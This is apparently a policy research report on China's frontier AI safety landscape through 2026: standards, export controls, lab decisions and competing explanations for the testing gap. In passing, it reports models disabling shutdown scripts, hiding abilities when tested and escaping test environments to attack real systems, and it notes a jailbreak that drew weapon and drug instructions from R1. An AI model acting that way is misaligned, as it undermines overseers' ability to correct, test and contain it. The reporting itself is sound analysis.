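According to the Carnegie Endowment, Version 2.0 covered catastrophic risks, loss of control and the misuse of open models in more depth than the first version. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

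CAICT's new benchmark added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. These additions may take a while to have an effect, because the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, according to Concordia AI.

The standards working group could have more influence over companies. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, has deputies from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates IT security. A standard from this group could shape the security review for chatbots, as the February 2024 standard was likely to do. But TC260's six priorities for 2026 are classifying applications by risk, assessing companies' security capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. None is specifically about weapons or thresholds for severe harm, though agent standards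 might cover some loss-of-control risks.

### How the official tone changed in 2026

Chinese officials became noticeably more worried about AI during the summer of 2026, mostly because of the best models' hacking ability. Policymakers had been concentrating on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. In September, the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could threaten national security.

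President Xi Jinping had already mentioned loss of control in his speech to the World AI Conference that July. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

On 1 September, Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) published the full list. Wang warned of "extreme" loss of control and cited recent cases in which models had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. She also said that AI was making it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, but she presented this as a threat to research ethics and did not mention biological weapons.

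Two weeks later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went into more detail. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that hid their abilities after detecting that they were being tested. TC260 also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Western safety frameworks deal with these problems too.

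One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and its wording closely follows a passage in Xi's speech. This suggests the topic has support from China's top leadership, which makes later rules more likely. But TC260 also calls innovation the first priority, and it treats common guidelines for catastrophic risk as a matter for further study.

The framework's chapter of guidance for developers is not legally binding. In a television interview carried in Chinese Press's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use to measure companies. A careful company might therefore follow it even while it is voluntary.

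CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun, one of the officials involved, describing a possible system that would combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and follow-up inspections by regulators. Another official, Wang Zhiwei, said that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking and urgently needed.

The day after Framework 3.0 came out, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that someone could use AI to make biological weapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered in part by pointing to the framework, which is voluntary, the business news outlet Yicai reported.

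In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A life-cycle standard could cover training and the release of model weights, which the chatbot rules mostly don't cover. Its effect on frontier safety would depend largely on whether it included dangerous-capability evaluations.

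Legal scholars have already suggested going further. Concordia AI describes a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would have developers monitor and assess their models to prevent catastrophic crises. The academy's model law also includes licences for high-risk AI activities, but neither idea is official policy.

### Whether the China AI Safety and Development Association constrains anyone

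The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that sponsored the revised pledges of July 2025, has no regulatory powers. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. CnAISDA represents China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes.

Some members test models, but the association isn't a central testing body like UK AISI. Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference in 2025 and 2026, thinks foreign observers were wrong to look for one. In his account, the Chinese government is deliberately spreading the work across several institutions. Shanghai AI Lab builds the technical tests, while institutes in Beijing define the risks and work on international standards.

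This division of labour may produce good research, but it gives nobody clear authority over companies. Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Zhipu before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve them. The lab also develops models, so it would be checking its competitors. The association is unlikely to have these powers if its most capable tester lacks them.

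The association's international role may also shrink. Geopolitechs predicted that China's World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as the country's main body for AI safety governance. The new organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, but Graylin describes its purpose as building infrastructure and skills, mainly in developing countries, so the organisation is unlikely to put more pressure on Chinese developers to test their models.

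### What the labs told the Asia Society

After talking to people at the July 2026 conference, Graylin concluded that Chinese frontier labs "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. The labs gave loss of control little priority, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

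This fits the absence of any reported dangerous-capability evaluations from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba by June 2026.

Several people also told Graylin that US limits on chip sales harm safety because labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. This is probably partly true, as thorough testing uses chips that a company could otherwise use for training or customers. But Chinese companies want the limits lifted anyway, so they have an interest in making the argument. A chip shortage also doesn't explain why a company would fail to publish a safety framework, since publishing one requires almost no computing power.

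Graylin doesn't name the labs behind his conclusion or say how many people he spoke to. Triolo is more optimistic in the same publication and describes a major evolution in Chinese thinking about safety since 2025. But most of Triolo's evidence comes from research institutes and standards bodies, so it doesn't contradict Graylin's point about companies.

Zhipu's delay, Moonshot's data filtering and DeepSeek's commissioned tests in the following months are better evidence against Graylin's conclusion. A company that saw safety only as compliance would have had little reason to do any of these things, unless it expected a rule or had received a private request. Graylin's description may still be right for most Chinese companies, since Alibaba and Tencent announced nothing similar.

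### Open weights and the October 2026 export controls

The Chinese state supports open weights but keeps the option of restricting them. Webster lists several reasons for it to support them, including goodwill towards China and more customers for Chinese cloud companies. The government also has security concerns, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. Two legal scholars at Tongji University have proposed such rules, along with a permanent centre for assessing open models.

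In July 2026, lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials had met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. Graylin thought the lab leaders might not have known about the plans, the government might have been divided, or the restrictions might have been narrower than reported.

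The proposal that followed on 16 October supports the last of these explanations. The ministries of commerce and science published a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, including 23 in AI. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ calculations
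- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro is smaller, but it ranks in the top ten. The restrictions would have little effect on the open versions of these models because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

New open releases would also be fairly easy. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, says that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which companies could get almost as soon as they applied. The controls don't cover access through an app or an API. Concordia AI's newsletter called them "not the end of open weight".

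While the draft is under consultation, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). That was six days after the announcement, so it seems unlikely that officials required lengthy safety tests first.

The three conditions also don't measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests or whether it could help someone make a weapon. A developer could register a very capable model and publish its weights without testing for either.

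Two other entries are more relevant to frontier safety. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. It is unclear whether either entry would cover a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. A cautious developer might weaken those skills so that neither entry applies.

Moonshot may have been such a developer. Yuyuan Tantian reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading AI companies before publishing it, but there is no public evidence that Moonshot was among them.

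The draft is also a reminder to developers that the government could become stricter. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off open models but is making clear that it can. Developers who depend on open releases therefore have a reason to avoid an embarrassing incident, even if no rule specifies how.

### Testing each change

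Two questions help to separate company initiative from state demands. Did a state demand come before the change, and did the company go beyond it? The table applies them to the main changes since late 2024:

| Change | What the state had done before | Did the company go beyond it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen companies sign safety pledges, December 2024 | CAICT drafted the pledges | No |
| DeepSeek publishes R1's safety results, September 2025 | Required content-safety checks for public chatbots | Yes in openness, but hardly in the risks it tested |
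| Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights, August 2026 | Xi had warned about loss of control | Yes |
| ByteDance creates a data and safety department, August 2026 | CAICT's pledges called for safety teams | Not clearly |
| Moonshot weakens its model's hacking ability, October 2026 | Officials had warned about AI hacking and proposed export controls | Yes |
| Zhipu helps write a framework for open-weight models, November 2026 | TC260 had warned that users can remove safeguards | Yes, on paper |
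| DeepSeek pays for severe-risk tests, November 2026 | Officials had described plans for third-party checks | Yes |

A company that goes beyond the published demands may still be responding to the state, because Chinese officials can also make requests in private. Many companies doing the same thing at once may be a sign of such requests. Seventeen companies signed the December 2024 pledges together, and thirteen signed a similar set on AI agents in February 2026. The industry alliance AIIA organised both.

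The changes that Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek announced between August and November 2026 look different, because several of their competitors announced nothing comparable. Officials are therefore unlikely to have privately ordered the whole industry to act, though they could still have approached the companies one by one.

Zhipu's delay is probably the best example of company initiative. It came before the regulator's September warning, Framework 3.0 and the export proposal, and Zhipu linked the delay to its own test results. But it came after the July reports of meetings between officials and technology companies, so Zhipu may have wanted to show that it could release open weights responsibly.

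DeepSeek is the hardest company to judge. Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned and that its valuation partly reflects expected state support. Even if no official asked DeepSeek to commission the tests, it had a stronger reason than most companies to do what the government seemed to want.

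## Deciding which explanations the evidence supports

The evidence best supports a combination of two explanations for the frontier-safety gap. The first is that Chinese developers faced little outside pressure to test for severe risks, which explains why they did so little for so long. The second is that their models became much better at hacking in 2026, which explains why they began to act then. The idea that fixed cultural attitudes stop Chinese companies from taking catastrophe seriously fits the evidence worst. How much each cause contributed is uncertain, because several of them would have produced the same evidence.

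### Six explanations and their predictions

The most complete account is Julia Chen's essay *Why Chinese companies aren't investing in frontier AI safety*, published in May 2026 on the blog Inferential Gap. Chen has spent most of her career in China's AI sector, according to the Roots of Progress profile *Julia Chen*. Her essay touches on the first five explanations below, and she says she is uncertain about their relative importance.

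- Capability lag: Chinese models were weaker, so severe risks seemed remote. Researchers at Chinese companies and universities gave Chen this reason, and some added that the government would step in if models became dangerous. It predicts little testing at first, then more as models approach a dangerous level.
- Scarce resources: thin margins and a shortage of chips left little for safety. Chen believes this, as do several of the people Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai. It predicts that richer companies will do more, and that cheap measures will come before expensive ones.
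- Content rules: Chinese regulation drew safety staff towards illegal and politically forbidden output. Chen makes this argument, and Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, supplies much of the evidence. It predicts that companies will test what regulators ask about and stop there.
- Missing institutions: China lacked the specialists, funders and campaigners who helped to build Western safety teams and criticised companies that fell short. Chen holds this view, and AI Frontiers describes China's safety field as far less mature than America's. It predicts that frontier-safety work will stay in a few research bodies, and that companies will act mainly when outsiders press them.
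- Attitudes: people in China find AI catastrophe less likely or less important, for cultural or philosophical reasons. Chen says many Western policy and safety experts believe that China doesn't care about frontier safety. She calls culture alone a lazy explanation, but thinks that public optimism about AI plays a part. If attitudes are fixed, companies should change little however capable their models become.
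- Unseen work: Chinese developers do more than foreigners realise but don't publish it, or publish it only in Chinese. Concordia AI's researchers made a broader version of this argument to the Carnegie Council, saying that China was much more active on AI safety than many Western commentators supposed. It predicts that tests will come to light when someone asks for them or translates them.

### How the developments fit

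In the table, "expected" means that the explanation makes the development more likely, and "unexpected" means less likely. The marks are judgments, and those in the attitudes column are based on the assumption that attitudes don't change.

| Development | Capability lag | Scarce resources | Content rules | Missing institutions | Fixed attitudes | Unseen work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies sign the Seoul commitments but publish no framework by December 2025 | Expected | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | Neutral | Unexpected |
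| Shanghai AI Lab publishes a full framework before any company does | Neutral | Expected | Expected | Expected | Unexpected | Neutral |
| DeepSeek publishes mostly content-safety results after reviewers ask about safety | Neutral | Neutral | Expected | Expected | Neutral | Unexpected |
| Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek report no dangerous-capability evaluations by June 2026 | Unexpected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
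| Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights after its hacking ability jumps | Expected | Expected | Unexpected | Neutral | Unexpected | Neutral |
| Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected | Neutral | Unexpected | Neutral |
| DeepSeek pays for severe-risk tests | Neutral | Neutral | Unexpected | Neutral | Unexpected | Neutral |

Adding up the marks in each column would be misleading because some developments are much more informative than others. For example, five of the six explanations predict that the three companies would report no dangerous-capability evaluations, so the absence of these reports doesn't help distinguish among those five.

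A lack of institutions is consistent with all the evidence up to June 2026, but it doesn't explain why companies changed afterwards. Capability lag explains those changes better than it explains the long silence before them.

### Pledges without frameworks

Zhipu's record shows that breaking a safety pledge had few consequences. In the prospectus for its January 2026 stock market listing, Zhipu highlighted that it was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. By then, its safety framework was more than ten months overdue. Chen cites a tracking project that found no evidence that Zhipu had met the commitments in any of five main areas by the deadline.

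So the signature was worth advertising to investors, and Zhipu apparently faced no consequences for failing to follow through. Chen argues that Western companies face more pressure. Communities that formed around the study of existential risk, along with large philanthropic donations, produced a supply of safety researchers. A company with a poor safety record can expect public criticism and may find it harder to hire. But five non-Chinese signatories also failed to publish a framework, so this pressure doesn't work on every company outside China.

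Writing a framework takes few resources, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for why some companies don't have one. The best defence of this explanation is that most of the resources are needed later, since a framework commits a company to testing its models and adding safeguards, which can be expensive. Chen notes that the system OpenAI uses to apply its safety policies has accounted for up to 16% of the computing power associated with some launches.

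Unseen work also explains the missing frameworks badly. If Zhipu already had internal thresholds, it could have kept its promise cheaply by publishing them.

### A framework from an institute but not from companies

Shanghai AI Lab's framework is the best early evidence against attributing the gap to national attitudes. The lab's researchers work in the same country and under the same government as the staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models they tested. If Chinese culture made catastrophic risk hard to take seriously, it should have affected the lab too.

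Prominent Chinese scientists have discussed AI risk for years. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers the views of three of them, including the lab's director, Zhou Bowen. Singer and colleagues trace China's national network of AI safety bodies to a small group of scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s.

Worried researchers may choose institutes while less worried ones choose companies. Attitudes inside companies could then still be part of the explanation, but they would depend on whom the companies hired, which can change much faster than a national culture.

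The lab's decision was also easier because it was advising other developers, so its thresholds couldn't block a launch of its own products. So by mid-2025, China had at least some people with the skills to write a framework and run the tests, but nobody who could make companies use them. AI Frontiers found that even the national network had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. The missing-institutions explanation is therefore more convincing if it means that companies faced too little pressure than if it means that China lacked expertise.

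### What DeepSeek published when reviewers asked

DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 after questions from Nature's reviewers, which shows that outside pressure can work on a Chinese company. The results came out eight months after the model, and such delays seem common. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and 22 of those results came after launch.

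The topics in DeepSeek's report fit the content-rules explanation. Colville describes a national standard from March 2025 that requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standard covers 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 commitments contributed to it. A company that already has such questions can easily publish something similar when a reviewer asks about safety.

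Colville's own tests suggest that companies put more effort into the subjects that regulators check. When he asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and defended the government's treatment of ethnic groups. He later reported in a China Media Project article that a simple, years-old jailbreak got R1 to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he asked the political question directly but disguised the requests about drugs and weapons.

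The best defence of the content-rules explanation is that nobody has yet tried its most direct test. Ng suggests that regulators could ask companies to include biological weapons in the self-assessments they already file. If regulators did this and companies quickly began testing for biological weapons risks, the old rules would look like an important cause of the gap. But content rules can't explain why, in late 2026, three companies went further than the rules required.

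The R1 report is also mild evidence against unpublished safety testing, because it gave DeepSeek a good opportunity to publish any tests for frontier risks, and DeepSeek published none. But DeepSeek may have been reluctant to discuss weapons or cyberattacks in a foreign journal, and there are later reports that it did run such tests privately.

The unseen-work explanation is stronger for research that foreigners overlook. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, admits he missed CAICT's detailed safety tests of coding models and wrongly concluded that its benchmark had become narrower. If a specialist can miss this work, officials who don't read Chinese probably miss much more. But CAICT's tests are not evidence that companies test their own models.

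### A delay that came when hacking ability rose

The timing of Zhipu's delay in August 2026 fits the capability-lag explanation. GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 at building attacks, and it was the only one of the three that its developer held back for safety reasons. Moonshot also published K3's weights 11 days after the model became available online, but Chen thinks the company needed that time for technical preparation.

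K3 was also much less dangerous than one might infer from its overall score. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 ran an attacker's own code, the most severe outcome, on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the best proprietary models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

The timing relative to American companies fits too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as skilled at cyber tasks as an Anthropic model from that February and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. In the spring, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 a few months later.

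Capability lag explains the years before 2026 less well. If Chinese companies had simply trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by about half a year, they would have been reporting dangerous-capability evaluations by 2025.

The best reply is that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders' tests. If OpenAI has tested an equally capable model and released it without serious harm, Alibaba may see little reason to repeat the tests. This would explain why Chinese companies became more careful only after American companies had begun to restrict their own models. The excuse is weaker for companies that publish weights, though, because OpenAI's models had safeguards that users couldn't remove.

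### Weighing the delay with numbers

A likelihood ratio shows how much more probable an event is under one explanation than under another. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose there was a 30% chance that a leading Chinese company would delay its weights over hacking ability that summer if capability lag explains the gap, and a 5% chance if fixed attitudes do:

30% ÷ 5% = 6

The delay is six times as probable under capability lag as under fixed attitudes. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give lag a probability of about 86%, and someone who had favoured fixed attitudes by three to one should now favour lag by two to one.

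The answer changes if Zhipu might have delayed the model for publicity. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a company would announce a delay for that reason, whichever explanation is right, and that this chance was independent of any real concern about safety. The delay then happens if the company has either motive:

- Under capability lag: 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 44%
- Under fixed attitudes: 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

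| What we assume about the delay | Probability under capability lag | Probability under fixed attitudes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of lag, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only concern about safety could have caused it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Concern or publicity could have caused it | 44% | 24% | 1.8 | 65% |
| Publicity was the only motive | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |

Publicity weakens the evidence because it gives a company that doesn't care about the risk a reason to act as if it does. If publicity was the only motive, the delay isn't evidence for either explanation.

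Several facts make that possibility worth taking seriously. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie promoted GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense". Subscribers to the company's coding plan could use the model the day it was announced. Before it could know the results of its remaining tests, Zhipu also said it would release the weights two weeks later.

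Chen thinks it should not have committed to a date. She prefers the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, a developer that says its staged releases won't automatically end with publishing the weights. Given these details, a ratio of about two seems more reasonable than six.

Moonshot's later decision is harder to explain as publicity, so it strengthens the case against fixed attitudes. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because Moonshot had seen how the public reacted to Zhipu's delay.

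### Attitudes that can change

Attitudes are a more plausible explanation if they can change. If the chance of a delay were 20% under slowly changing attitudes, the ratio in the simplest version of the example would fall from 6 to 1.5. The delay would then be very weak evidence about whether lag or attitudes mattered more.

Some evidence supports this milder version. Chen cites a survey in which 83% of people in China said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in the United States. She connects this optimism to decades in which technology and living standards improved together. Many of the Chinese researchers she spoke to thought AI catastrophe far-fetched. Some trusted the country to handle a crisis and mentioned its strict pandemic controls. But their answers seemed instinctive to her, and she thinks patient discussion could change some minds. She warns that her sample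 was small.

Graylin also found that people at Chinese labs described artificial general intelligence differently, as a system "smart enough to do human work" rather than a conscious or godlike one. People who expect that kind of system may be slower to worry about losing control of it.

Zhipu's history fits the explanation that attitudes change through contact with foreign researchers, since its chief executive and Tang both signed statements from international safety meetings two years before the delay. Moonshot fits this explanation less well, because it changed a release without having signed either set of pledges.

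Other industries are further evidence that a national safety culture isn't fixed. Chen notes China's good safety record in aviation and nuclear power, and cites research on how foreign companies helped Chinese firms improve through industry associations. Colville is less hopeful, arguing in his second article for the China Media Project that local governments have often put growth ahead of safety rules and that people widely ignored basic safety protocols under the zero-Covid policy. Both can be right, and incentives explain the difference better than culture does, because safety can be good where companies have strong reasons to maintain it and poor where officials reward speed.

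### Money at Zhipu and elsewhere

Zhipu's record in 2026 is the best evidence for the scarce-resources explanation. After its listing in January, the company sold new shares worth about $4 billion. In a letter to staff on 11 July, Tang announced a plan to spend about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Chen takes this as a sign that Zhipu is expanding its safety work as its models and finances improve.

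The plan is still only a promise. Chen notes that the letter followed a volatile week for Zhipu's shares and was partly meant to justify expensive research to investors. She proposed two early tests of whether the company was serious: how much it disclosed about its safety evaluations when it released GLM-5.3's weights, and whether it hired many interpretability researchers. The model card contained no safety-test results, so Zhipu did badly on the first test.

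Money doesn't explain the differences between companies either. Alibaba and Tencent are much richer than Zhipu, but neither announced a comparable change in 2026. In May, Chen checked the latest launch documents from eight leading Chinese developers, including Tencent and ByteDance, and found no safety-test results in any of them.

Defenders of the explanation could answer that the main shortage is of chips, which even a rich company can't freely buy. Leaders at Alibaba and DeepSeek have blamed limited computing power for the lag behind American models, and Graylin adds that companies also lose engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Such a shortage probably does reduce testing, but Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from other developers in its first round, so a large company could presumably run similar tests on one of its own.

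### Other causes that could leave the same signs

Western developers were also changing, so the gap could grow without Chinese developers doing less. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled that year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five Western companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of the difference therefore comes from Western rules. Chen notes that the California and New York laws apply above a training threshold that no known Chinese model had reached by May 2026. Western companies also did more when the law required it, which is a reason to favour explanations based on rules over those based on attitudes.

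Several causes can also act together. A company might skip testing because the risk seems remote, because its chips are busy or because nobody outside will complain. If each reason is enough on its own, removing one won't change anything. Zhipu's case is hard to interpret because three things changed in the first eight months of 2026: it raised billions of dollars, its models became much better at hacking, and American companies restricted theirs. We can't tell from this one case which change mattered most, or whether Zhipu needed all three.

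Companies may also copy one another without sharing the same concerns. Tang mentions in his letter that leading models elsewhere had been held back over safety risks, and Chen thinks American AI leaders have clearly influenced him. Singer describes a similar habit among Chinese officials, who often launch a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

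Precautions copied from another company can still make a model safer, but they may not last. If Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 mainly because Anthropic had restricted Mythos, it may stop taking such precautions when American companies do.

Foreign customers are another possible cause. Graylin reports that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth for Chinese labs, because domestic users pay little for text models. According to Colville, an official expert commentary said that an earlier Chinese safety framework would help to "gain international trust" and let Chinese AI expand globally. Chen expected several Chinese companies to rush to meet the European Union's requirements before enforcement began in August 2026. Zhipu delayed releasing its weights that month, but there is no direct evidence that the European rules caused the delay.

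If foreign customers or regulators were responsible, this would partly support the missing-institutions explanation, because outside pressure would have worked but would have come from abroad.

The Chinese government may also have influenced Zhipu. *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists Zhipu among the companies that regulators consulted in July about export controls on AI models. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. If the summary is accurate, Zhipu knew about the possible controls before it delayed releasing its weights. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the government adjusts its balance between control and growth according to how strong it thinks China is in technology. Capability could therefore have affected Zhipu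 both by making its model more dangerous and by making officials more attentive.

### What would separate the remaining explanations

Capability lag, missing institutions and slowly changing attitudes all remain plausible explanations. The most useful new evidence would be how Chinese companies treat models well behind the frontier. If lag is the main cause, they will test and restrict only their most capable models, as Zhipu did when it delayed GLM-5.3 but not the smaller Flash model. If attitudes or institutions have changed, companies should start routinely evaluating weaker models for dangerous capabilities too, as Anthropic did when its models still seemed to pose little danger.

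A result on biological weapons would also be more informative than another hacking test. Hacking skill attracts headlines and customers, so a company has several reasons to report it. A company gains much less by announcing how far its model could help someone make a pathogen. If Zhipu or Moonshot published a serious biology evaluation with its next model before any rule required one, real concern about safety would be a much better explanation than publicity.

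Alibaba's next very capable open-weight model would provide a different test, because Alibaba has more money than Zhipu and hasn't announced a similar safety delay. If the model reaches GLM-5.3's level on ExploitBench and Alibaba delays it or reports what it tested, capability lag would be a more convincing explanation for the whole industry. If Alibaba releases the weights without such testing, Zhipu's delay would look more like the choice of one company's leaders.

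Chen has also suggested giving developers tightly controlled access to shared computers for safety tests. If Chinese companies were offered this access and still didn't test, it would be hard to blame the gap on a shortage of chips. Test results dated before 2026 would be the decisive evidence of unseen safety work. A company that had been testing privately could publish them now, with dangerous details removed.
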